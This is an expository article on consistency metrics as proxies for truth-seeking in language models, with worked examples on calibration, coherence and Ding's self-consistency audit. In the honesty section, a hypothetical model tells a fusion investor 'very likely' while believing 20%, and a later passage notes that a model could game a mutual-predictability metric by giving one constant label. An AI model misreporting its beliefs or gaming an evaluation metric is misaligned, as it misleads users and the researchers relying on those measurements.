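# Consistency metrics as proxies for truth-seeking when no ground truth is available

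## What consistency metrics measure and what they are meant to replace

A consistency metric scores a language model by how well its outputs agree with one another, or with a rule they should jointly satisfy. Researchers use these metrics when they have no ground truth, meaning independently established right answers, to grade the model against. They repeat a question, reword it, or ask related questions, and then look for answers that conflict.

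A language model might give a 60% probability that a commercial fusion plant will supply electricity to a public grid before 2040. Nobody can score that forecast today, and a researcher can learn very little from a single number. But the researcher can ask the question fifty times, ask for the probability that no plant will do so, track how the estimate changes as the model reasons, and compare it with the model's answers about reactor costs and licensing. These checks require only the model's outputs, so researchers can run them before the outcome is known.

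Testing models on old questions with known outcomes only partly solves the problem. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often do not know what a model's training data contained, so the model may recall a past outcome rather than predict it. Some new kinds of question also have no suitable past cases. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by a different obstacle, which is that people cannot reliably judge a more capable model's work on some tasks. On other questions, people dispute what a right answer would even be, and waiting for an outcome would not settle the dispute.

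### Truth-seeking, accuracy, honesty and calibration

An answer key lets us measure accuracy, meaning whether an answer matches the facts. If a model predicts that a fusion plant will deliver power, and one does in 2038, the prediction was accurate even if the model reached it by luck.

Honesty depends on whether what a system says matches what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer honest when it reports the value that the system considers most probable. Suppose the model tells a fusion investor "yes, very likely" but puts the chance at 20% when asked neutrally. Its answer to the investor is dishonest, even if the plant gets built. A model that tells everyone 20% may be badly wrong but still honest. Friedl and colleagues note that honesty is therefore always attainable, whereas truthfulness can require knowledge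 that a system lacks.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as operationally undefined when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a consistency check. They ask the model about a proposition three times without pressure to lie, add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. They use consistency only to decide whether the model has a belief, and separately compare that belief with the ground truth to decide whether it is correct.

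Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. It is a property of a set of forecasts, so the 60% on fusion is neither well nor badly calibrated by itself. If the model gives 60% to a hundred different events and about sixty of them happen, it is well calibrated at that level. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, lists good calibration as one of the marks of a "broadly truthful" system.

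Truth-seeking concerns the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an essay from a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, locates it in a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning. Imagine that the model's training text is full of the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away, and that the model leans towards 20% as a result. If it reports 20% because that is what people usually say, it is honest but not truth-seeking. A truth-seeking model would treat the 20% as a starting point, look at construction schedules and experimental results, and move up or down as they warrant. Truth-seeking, then, is reasoning that moves beliefs toward the truth, including against what the system first believed. (United States procurement policy uses the word differently: both the executive order printed in the Federal Register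 (2025) and the memorandum by Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, require "truth-seeking" models to answer factual prompts truthfully and objectively, which is closer to accuracy.)

The phrase "toward the truth" makes this definition hard to apply. The essay considers three interpretations: power to predict future observations, a match with some fundamental reality, and survival of attempts at falsification. It finds all three hard to turn into a working measure outside fields such as mathematics. It therefore lists seven things that truth-seeking is not, including confirmation bias and inconsistent beliefs. Researchers can measure signs of both in a model's outputs without labels. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, which introduces the software behind the essay, accordingly offers several measures of truth-seeking,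 including ground-truth accuracy and two consistency metrics.

### Four kinds of consistency

The self-consistency score C measures agreement between repeated answers. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and computes the share of answers that match the most common one. If 41 of the model's 50 answers to the fusion question are "yes", C is 0.82. A related metric, semantic entropy, measures the spread of answers after grouping differently worded ones by meaning.

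Some consistency metrics check whether a model's forecasts for related events obey the laws of probability. If the model gives a 60% chance that there will be a fusion plant before 2040 and a 55% chance that there won't, the two add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong. Paleka and colleagues test forecasts against ten such rules, and one of their scores is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the inconsistent forecasts.

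**Unpredictable belief updates.** A reasoner who starts at 60% and expects to end at 75% should say 75% now. The expected change in a belief, given the current belief, should therefore be zero, which statisticians call the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by collecting a model's beliefs at the start and end of its reasoning on many questions and measuring how well the starting beliefs predict the change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents. It interprets a positive slope between starting belief and change as entrenchment, where high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, and a negative slope as over-reaction.

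**Mutual predictability** is how well a judge model can predict a model's answers to some questions from its answers to others. A judge that has read the model's views on reactor costs, licensing and plasma physics should be able to guess the model's view on the 2040 plant if all these views come from one coherent picture. Wen and colleagues compute the score for yes-or-no labels by hiding each label in turn, computing its probability given all the others, and summing the logarithms of those probabilities.

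These metrics need different numbers of questions. C can be computed by asking a single question enough times. A logical check needs at least two related questions, and the martingale test needs a whole set because its slope describes a tendency across cases. If a model updates from 60% to 75% on fusion, it may be responding fairly to good evidence or just reinforcing its first opinion, and nobody can tell which from that case alone.

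### Scores that need labels

Researchers test whether these metrics are related to truth by comparing them with a model's performance on questions with known answers. They often use four measures in these comparisons.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with outcomes coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the fusion plant runs in time and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, which researchers use as the baseline for someone with no knowledge of the questions.

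Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, compares two orderings and ignores how far apart the scores are. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on consistency and 1, 2, 4, 3 on accuracy, ρ is 0.8.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two correct answers have self-consistency scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.4, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.75.

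The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For example, if a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, computes ECE with C in place of confidence, but warns that C is not a probability in the formal sense. On a question with four options, C cannot fall below one quarter, even for a model that picks at random.

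### From labelled questions to unlabelled ones

Nobody can compute any of these scores for the fusion question before it resolves, so the case for using a consistency metric on it takes two steps. Researchers first choose a validation domain, a set of questions with labels, and check whether the metric tracks accuracy there. If it does, they trust the metric in a target domain, which has no labels.

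Paleka and colleagues first compare consistency with Brier scores on forecasting questions that had already resolved, all about events after the models' training cutoff. They then build a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028. In another paper, He and colleagues validate their metric on questions from event forecasting and from the acceptance decisions of a scientific conference. They then apply it to r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. They describe the metric as "a useful proxy of the truth-seeking ability" of a model's reasoning.

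The second step is much larger for moral or political argument than for long-range forecasting. A question that resolves in 2028 is the same kind of question as one that resolved in 2024, only further off, yet Paleka and colleagues still present the extension to longer horizons and smarter forecasters as a hypothesis. Moving from forecasting to moral or political argument changes the kind of question. In both cases, the labels needed to test the second step are missing.

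Accuracy on labelled questions is also a proxy for truth-seeking, because a model can score well by memorising answers rather than reasoning. He and colleagues guard against this by choosing forecasting questions that resolved after the models' knowledge cutoffs. This rules out plain recall, but they still judge the reasoning by a score for the final answer.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question, an example Paleka and colleagues mention themselves, shows why the inference from consistency to truth-seeking needs testing. It gives 50% to a fusion plant before 2040 and 50% to no fusion plant before 2040, which add up to 100%, so it passes the negation check. It passes the paraphrase check because rewording the question doesn't change its answer. It also passes a check on conditional forecasts, which requires the probability of an event to equal the weighted average of its probability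 if a second event happens and its probability if that event doesn't.

The constant forecaster, which gives every question a probability of 0.5, satisfies seven of the ten rules. It violates the rule for joint events, among others. If it assigns 0.5 to a fusion plant before 2040, and 0.5 to a second plant given the first, it should assign 0.25 to both together, but it assigns 0.5.

The system also scores well on the other kinds of consistency. Repeated samples always agree, so C is 1. Its beliefs never change, so nobody can predict a change in them. A judge that has seen three of its answers can predict all the rest. Wen and colleagues note that a model can inflate their own metric in the same way, by giving every item the same label, and they add logical constraints to prevent this. The system's Brier score is always 0.25, and it is perfectly calibrated if half the events in the test set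 occur.

Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster will struggle to pass a wide variety of consistency checks without a consistent model of the world. This is plausible. A constant forecaster, which gives every question the same probability, would fail some of the checks, but a system whose model of the world is consistent and wrong could still pass them.

Suppose the second system answers "yes" to the fusion question in all fifty samples, gives the event 95% and its negation 5%, and gives compatible answers on costs and licensing. Then C is 1, the negation check passes, and the judge model easily predicts its answers. If there is no plant by 2040, its Brier score on the question is 0.95², about 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 of the system that had no relevant information. A wrong answer that a model gives in every sample is a self-consistent error, and drawing five hundred samples instead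 of fifty would only produce it more often.

Ding attributes such errors to causes such as a memorised rule of thumb, a shared misconception, and a habit of favouring whichever option is in a certain position. *Truthful AI* gives an early example from the language model GPT-3, which would repeat the common belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) points out, in a study of AI agents, that self-consistency can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when a model's samples are unanimous. If a model answers a hundred questions unanimously and gets sixty right, C is 1 for all hundred answers, so its AUROC is 0.5.

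## When consistency is evidence of truth

The value of consistency as evidence of truth depends on how a model's errors arise. If its wrong answers tend to vary between attempts, repeated agreement is a good sign that the model is right, but if the same cause makes it wrong every time, agreement is almost no evidence.

### Independent errors

If five sampled answers to a yes-or-no question each have an independent 60% chance of being right, all five are right with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, since any of the five could be the wrong one, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346. These add up to 0.683, so a majority vote is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single answer.

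Unanimous answers do better than that. All five samples are wrong with probability 0.4⁵, or 0.010, so they are unanimous in 0.088 of cases and right in 0.078. A unanimous answer is therefore right 88% of the time. The other possible splits fall in between:

| Split of the five samples | Self-consistency score C | How often it happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 8.8% | 88% |
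| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 33.6% | 77% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 57.6% | 60% |

In this model, a higher C means a more reliable answer. The majority of 25 samples is right about 85% of the time, and that figure approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting. The effect reverses when each sample is more likely to be wrong than right. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a unanimous answer only 12% of the time.

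Now suppose all five samples share one source of error, such as a misconception in the training data, so that they are either all right or all wrong. They then always agree, and their answer is right 60% of the time, the same as a single sample.

Even a small amount of shared error makes unanimity much weaker evidence of truth. Suppose the samples share an error source on one question in ten and are independent on the rest. They always agree on the shared questions and rarely do on the others, so the shared tenth supplies more than half of all unanimous answers. The accuracy of a unanimous answer falls from 88% with full independence to 73%.

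The calculation requires a language model's samples to be independent given the right answer. Drawing each sample afresh only makes them independent given the model and the question. Consider two models that are each right 60% of the time on average. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, while the second always gets the same 60 questions in a hundred right and the other 40 wrong. The software draws fresh samples from both, but only the first model has the accuracies in the table. The second makes self-consistent errors, which more samples can't reveal. If researchers poll several different models instead, they have to measure how far those models' errors overlap.

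### Coherent probabilities

Logical checks on forecasts work even when errors are not independent, because probabilities of 0.6 for an event A and 0.6 for not-A conflict however the forecaster arrived at them. The usefulness of these checks depends on how much accuracy the forecaster gains by correcting the inconsistency.

The traditional argument for correcting inconsistent probabilities is that they can lead to a guaranteed loss of money. Suppose a forecaster will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a milder example, in which someone with probabilities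 of 0.51 and 0.51 pays $1.02 for a certain $1. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets from the bettor instead of selling them.

The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. According to the encyclopedia's main entry on the subject, philosophers have disagreed about what he meant to show and whether a convincing version exists. One worry is that losing money is a practical problem, which the forecaster could avoid by refusing to bet.

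*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) distinguishes two senses of coherence introduced by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. In the first, the forecaster's prices never lead to a sure loss. In the second, which doesn't involve bets, no other set of forecasts gets a better Brier score in every possible outcome. If another set does, the original forecasts are "dominated".

The forecast of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for not-A is dominated. If A happens, the squared errors are 0.4² for A and 0.6² for not-A, which add up to 0.52. If A doesn't happen, the two terms swap and the sum is the same. Moving both numbers to 0.5 lowers the sum to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case, so the forecaster improves her score without learning anything about A.

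A graph with the probability of A on one axis and the probability of not-A on the other shows why this works. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The summed squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to whichever outcome occurs. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Moving there brings the forecast closer to both outcomes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to each falls by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

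*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that, for any finite list of events, every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival that scores better in every possible outcome, while no coherent forecast has a rival that always does at least as well. De Finetti had proved this for the Brier score. The paper uses a broader notion of distance to extend the result to every continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses later extensions.

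The Brier score is proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because she would expect an error of 0.48 if she reported 0.6 and only 0.47 if she reported 0.65. Absolute error also removes the benefit of coherence in our example. The incoherent pair of 0.6 and 0.6 gets a total penalty of 1 whatever happens, as does the coherent pair of 0.5 and 0.5, and no other coherent pair does better in both outcomes.

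Even under the Brier score, the theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast beats the incoherent one. If the incoherent forecast gives 0.6 to both A and not-A, the coherent forecasts that beat it whether or not A happens give A a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51. A forecaster who says 0.1 for A and 0.9 for not-A is coherent, but if A happens her summed squared error is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, more than three times that of the incoherent forecaster. If A doesn't happen, it is only 0.02. We can't tell from her coherence which of these outcomes to expect. Coherence removes a guaranteed loss, but the rest of the score depends on what the forecaster knows about A.

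Inconsistent probabilities guarantee some loss of accuracy, but the loss is often small. If the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 + d, moving both by the same amount until they add up to 1 reduces the summed squared error by d²/2. A model that gives 60% to a fusion plant before 2040 and 55% to no such plant would reduce its error by only about 0.011. So if researchers find that forecasters with violations this large are also far less accurate, the violations can't explain most of the difference. Poor knowledge or careless reasoning probably causes both problems. Consistency would then be a useful indicator of accuracy, but only while inconsistency and inaccuracy continue to occur together.

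### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Under some conditions, disagreement can be used to estimate the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different random seeds. They then counted how often the two classifiers gave different labels to new images, which requires no ground-truth labels.

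If both classifiers are wrong on 10% of the images, they could make exactly the same mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different images and disagree on 20%. Jiang and colleagues found that the disagreement rate was close to the error rate across three standard image datasets and several kinds of neural network. The match was closest when the two classifiers had been trained on different images. When they had been trained on the same images, disagreement tended to underestimate the error, which was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

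They also proved that if the ensemble is calibrated, the two rates are equal on average over the randomness in training. The ensemble is all the classifiers that the training procedure could have produced, and its confidence in a label is the share of them that would choose it.

Calibration matters, for example, for the images that 80% of these classifiers would label "cat" and 20% would label "dog". Two classifiers picked at random disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these images are cats and 20% are dogs. A random classifier then wrongly outputs "cat" with probability 0.8 × 0.2 and wrongly outputs "dog" with probability 0.2 × 0.8, so its error rate is also 0.32. But if only 60% of the images are cats, the error rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, while the disagreement rate is still 0.32 because it doesn't depend on what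 the images show.

The same arithmetic applies to two samples from a language model, since the theorem holds for any source of randomness. A model that always gives the same answer to a question can be wrong on 40% of questions and still have a disagreement rate of zero.

Calibration and independence are separate assumptions, and a model can satisfy one without the other. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, two of its samples disagree 48% of the time, but each is wrong only 40% of the time, so the disagreement rate overestimates the error rate. This model is underconfident because the answer it gives in 60% of samples is right on every question.

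Jiang and colleagues observed in their experiments that ensembles were calibrated, but they did not prove that ensembles will be. They noted that their guarantee applies only if we know in advance that the ensemble is calibrated. They also trained classifiers on one style of image and tested them on another, using photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches. For classifiers first trained on a large general image collection, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of styles. It did not match when they went from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs.

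Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that these limits may make the theorem impractical. They show that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels for that dataset, which researchers could use to measure the error rate directly.

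Disagreement did track error in the experiments, and this objection doesn't change that. But it means the theorem can't justify using disagreement where there are no labels at all. There, the researcher has to assume that calibration carries over from the validation domain, and the failures with cartoons and sketches show that it sometimes doesn't.

### Coherence and testimony

Epistemologists have long debated whether beliefs that fit together are more likely to be true. They use "coherence" to mean mutual support, which is different from obeying the laws of probability. For example, "John was at the crime scene", "John owns the type of gun that the robber used" and "John deposited a large sum the next day" support one another, although none follows from the other two. The philosopher C. I. Lewis called a set of statements "congruent" if each becomes more probable given all the rest, which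 is close to mutual predictability.

An old objection is that a set of beliefs can be coherent without having any connection to the world. Equally coherent sets may also contradict one another, in which case they can't all be true. Lewis answered this by comparing beliefs with the reports of unreliable witnesses. If several witnesses independently tell the same story, it's probably true, because there are so many false stories they could have told instead.

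Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence of truth when there are many false stories they could tell. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, both are right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so when they agree they are right 69% of the time. If they instead choose among one true story and a hundred equally tempting false ones, they agree on a false story with probability 0.0016, so when they agree they are right more than 99% of the time. But if one false story is much more tempting than the others, most of this advantage disappears.

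Lewis thought that each witness must have at least some credibility for agreement to count. Another philosopher, Laurence BonJour, replied that independence was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, an entry by the philosopher Erik Olsson, reports that Michael Huemer and Olsson himself later proved Lewis right, given two conditions:

- **Conditional independence.** Once we know whether the reported claim is true, one witness's report tells us nothing more about what another will say.
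- **No individual credibility.** Hearing a single report doesn't change the probability of the claim.

Under these conditions, each report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so any number of matching reports leaves the claim's probability unchanged. For example, five fair coins that all land on "yes" are no evidence that the answer is yes. If the reports are independent and each one raises the claim's probability, their agreement raises it more than any single report would. Huemer has since rejected this way of formalising the conditions, but the encyclopedia entry describes it as the standard one.

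It might seem to follow that, for independent and credible witnesses, more coherent testimony is always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that it isn't. In their model, each witness reports a different claim, and all witnesses are equally reliable. A witness's reliability r is 1 minus the ratio between the chance of the report if the claim is false and the chance of the report if it is true. A witness who is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, so r is one third. They write aᵢ for the probability, before anyone testifies, that exactly i of the n claims are false. The probability that all the claims are true, given the reports, is then

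a₀ / (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + … + aₙ(1 − r)ⁿ).

The formula gives the same 88% as before for five witnesses who all say "yes" to one question, if r is one third and "yes" and "no" start out equally likely. In that case a₀ and a₅ are both 0.5 and the other terms are zero.

Bovens and Hartmann then compare two sets of three claims:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | Probability all true if r = 0.9 | Probability all true if r = 0.5 |
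|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With highly reliable witnesses, Set 2 is more likely to be entirely true. Such witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, and this is less likely in Set 2. With less reliable witnesses, two mistakes become a realistic possibility, and the other set is more likely to be entirely true because Set 2 has a 0.70 prior probability of exactly two false claims.

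A measure of coherence depends only on the claims and their probabilities, so it ranks the two sets the same way regardless of how reliable the witnesses are. Ranking Set 1 as more coherent is wrong at r = 0.9, and ranking Set 2 as more coherent is wrong at r = 0.5. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that we should probably give up the idea that every pair of sets can be ranked by coherence.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, points out that a measure could also escape by giving the two sets the same score. He offers a different proof, in which two witnesses make the same report. Each witness is either completely reliable, with probability r, or answers at random. (This r is the chance that a witness is reliable, unlike Bovens and Hartmann's r.) If the claim had probability h to begin with, its probability after both reports is

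(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

When two witnesses agree, a surprising claim (h = 0.05) can end up more or less probable than a less surprising one (h = 0.3), depending on r. If r is 0.5, the surprising claim is more probable, at 96% against 89%. Witnesses answering at random would rarely both hit on such an unlikely claim, so their agreement suggests that they are reliable. If r is 0.1, the surprising claim is less probable, at 35% against 45%, because the witnesses are probably answering at random and the claim's low starting probability counts for more. Any measure that scores the two cases differently must therefore rank them wrongly for one of these values of r. A measure that gives every case of complete agreement the same score avoids this error but can't help us choose between the claims.

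Mutual predictability has a similar problem, because the score doesn't measure how reliable the model is on the subject, which also affects how likely its answers are to be true.

Both impossibility results depend on what must stay fixed when we compare two sets. Schupbach (2007) argues in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* that other plausible choices avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result. Olsson warns in the encyclopedia entry that this strategy can go too far, because holding enough things fixed makes coherence lead to truth by definition.

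A more promising way to defend coherence is to measure how often it helps, without claiming that it always does. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a measure that tracks truth better than its rivals. Hartmann had earlier helped prove one of the impossibility results, but he and Trpin now argue that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence.

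This is a reasonable case for using consistency metrics on questions without labels, where researchers lack direct evidence. However, coherence can be the best available guide and still be a poor one, and its success in most simulated cases doesn't show how often it will help with a particular model's answers.

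## How a proxy is validated: correlation, ranking and calibration

Researchers need labelled questions to find out how often a particular model's consistent answers are also correct, and what they learn depends on which comparison they make. A metric can help separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones and still give a poor estimate of how many are correct. It can also rank several models correctly without helping to decide which of one model's answers to trust.

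### An audit of self-consistency

Ding's July 2026 audit tests the self-consistency score C on two sets of hard questions. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. AIME is an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course put overlapping sets of these questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano. They sampled 50 answers to each question, for a total of 265,000 samples. They took the most common answer to each question as the model's answer and checked it against the answer key.

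Ding computed Spearman's ρ between C and the correctness of the majority answer in twelve conditions, each with one benchmark, one model and one style of prompt. The correlation was positive in all twelve but never high, ranging from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. Agreement should be stronger evidence of correctness on AIME, where each question has 999 possible wrong answers, than on GPQA, where each has three, because wrong answers are less likely to match when there are more of them.

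These are the GPQA results for four of the conditions:

| Model | Average C | Share right | ρ | ECE | Share wrong when C is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the models but got slightly fewer questions right than mini. Its C was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases. Keeping only those answers would have lowered its GPQA error rate only slightly, from 52% to 48%.

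GPT-4.1's ECE of 0.41 equals the gap between its average C of 0.89 and its accuracy of 0.48, which happens when C is too high, or at least never too low, in every confidence bin. The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. Treated as the probability that GPT-4.1's answer is right, C scores 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would score. In all six GPQA conditions, C ranked answers better than chance but had a worse Brier score than a constant 50%.

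The data have weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini on known versions, using 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. Both models got 48% right, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent (0.89 against 0.82). Its ECE was again higher and its ρ lower, but with so few questions those two differences could easily be due to chance.

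Ding also chose the study's two main comparisons after earlier analyses and a round of review, so the paper treats their p-values as descriptive and doesn't claim to have confirmed a hypothesis. In one of these comparisons, ρ on GPQA is 0.18 lower for GPT-4.1 than for mini.

The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and lack the training in long reasoning that newer models have. As an exploratory check, Ding took 10 samples per question from three of Anthropic's newer Claude models. The largest, Opus 4.7, had an average C of 0.94 and got 58% of 48 GPQA questions right, while the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 got 63% right. ρ was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet. This resembles the pattern in the GPT-4.1 family, but Sonnet got only two more questions right than Opus.

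### Ranking answers, estimating probabilities and limiting errors

Researchers who say that a score "predicts" correctness may mean one of three things. They may mean that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, which is a claim about ranking. They may mean that the score can be read as a probability, so that about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Or they may mean that a fixed cutoff limits errors, for example that no more than 5% of the answers scoring above 0.8 are wrong.

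A correlation supports only the claim about ranking. Suppose a model answers five questions, with 50 samples each, and we compare C with a second score that is 0.40 for every answer:

| Answer | Right? | C | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 3 | No | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | No | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 5 | No | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Both right answers have a higher C than all the wrong ones, so the ranking is perfect and AUROC is 1. But C averages 0.96 and only 40% of the answers are right, so if all five fall into one confidence bin, the ECE is 0.56. A cutoff of 0.8 lets through all five answers, three of them wrong. The constant score of 0.4 has an ECE of zero because it equals the fraction of answers that are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't help anyone choose between the answers.

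Ranking measures can't detect this kind of miscalibration. Halving every C changes the implied probabilities but not the order of the answers, so ρ and AUROC stay the same.

Ranking is enough for some purposes. An editor with time to check 100 of a model's 1,000 answers can start with the lowest scores without knowing what a score of 0.7 means. Ding simulated another such use, a rule that stops sampling a question once the answers agree. The rule used 60% fewer samples on average without changing the error rate. But an editor who wants to publish all answers above a cutoff unchecked needs to know how many of them will be wrong.

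A calibrated score gives her a limit on the error rate directly, because at most 20% of the answers that score 0.8 or more should be wrong. With an uncalibrated score, she can set a limit if she has labels. In the example above, a cutoff of 0.97 accepts only right answers, but five answers are far too few to rely on. If the true error rate above a cutoff is 5%, a random set of 59 accepted answers has a 4.8% chance of containing no errors (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, she needs at least 59 labelled answers above the cutoff, all of them right. These should not be the answers she used to choose the cutoff, since she probably picked it partly because it happened to do well on those.

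The same consistency cutoff can give very different error rates in different studies, so the cutoff alone is not enough to predict the error rate. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and calculations based on financial tables. They compared each model's answer with its answers to three altered versions of the question, for example with different wording or reordered options. Only 5.8% of the answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 were wrong, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1 in Ding's audit. The two studies measure consistency differently, and the finance questions were much easier for the models, which got fewer than 9% of them wrong overall.

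Answers above the cutoff can also have a low error rate but still contain a large share of all errors. In the finance study, about 90% of answers passed the cutoff and contained 60% of the mistakes, so the filter cut the error rate by about a third. Zhang and colleagues report that a stricter cutoff removes few of the remaining errors, and that the effect of raising it levels off at about 0.6. The leveling off is partly due to how they compute consistency. For a set of four multiple-choice answers, their score is 1 if all agree and 0.59 if one differs, so every cutoff from 0.6 to 1 accepts the same sets.

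### Comparing models and comparing answers

Researchers can calculate the correlation between consistency and accuracy across models, with one data point per model, or across one model's answers to different questions. The two results can be completely different. Suppose three models each answer ten questions, five with a C slightly above the model's average and five with a C slightly below it:

| Model | Average C | Accuracy | Right answers among the five with higher C | Right answers among the five with lower C |
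|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 40% | 2 (C = 0.6) | 2 (C = 0.4) |
| Medium | 0.7 | 60% | 3 (C = 0.8) | 3 (C = 0.6) |
| Large | 0.9 | 80% | 4 (C = 1.0) | 4 (C = 0.8) |

Across the three models, average C and accuracy are perfectly correlated. Within each model, however, accuracy is the same whether C is low or high. C would therefore help someone choose among the models, but it would not help someone who has already chosen the large model decide which of its answers to check.

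Pooling all thirty answers hides the problem. The AUROC is 0.5 for each model separately, but the pooled AUROC is 0.66 because answers with a high C come mostly from the large model.

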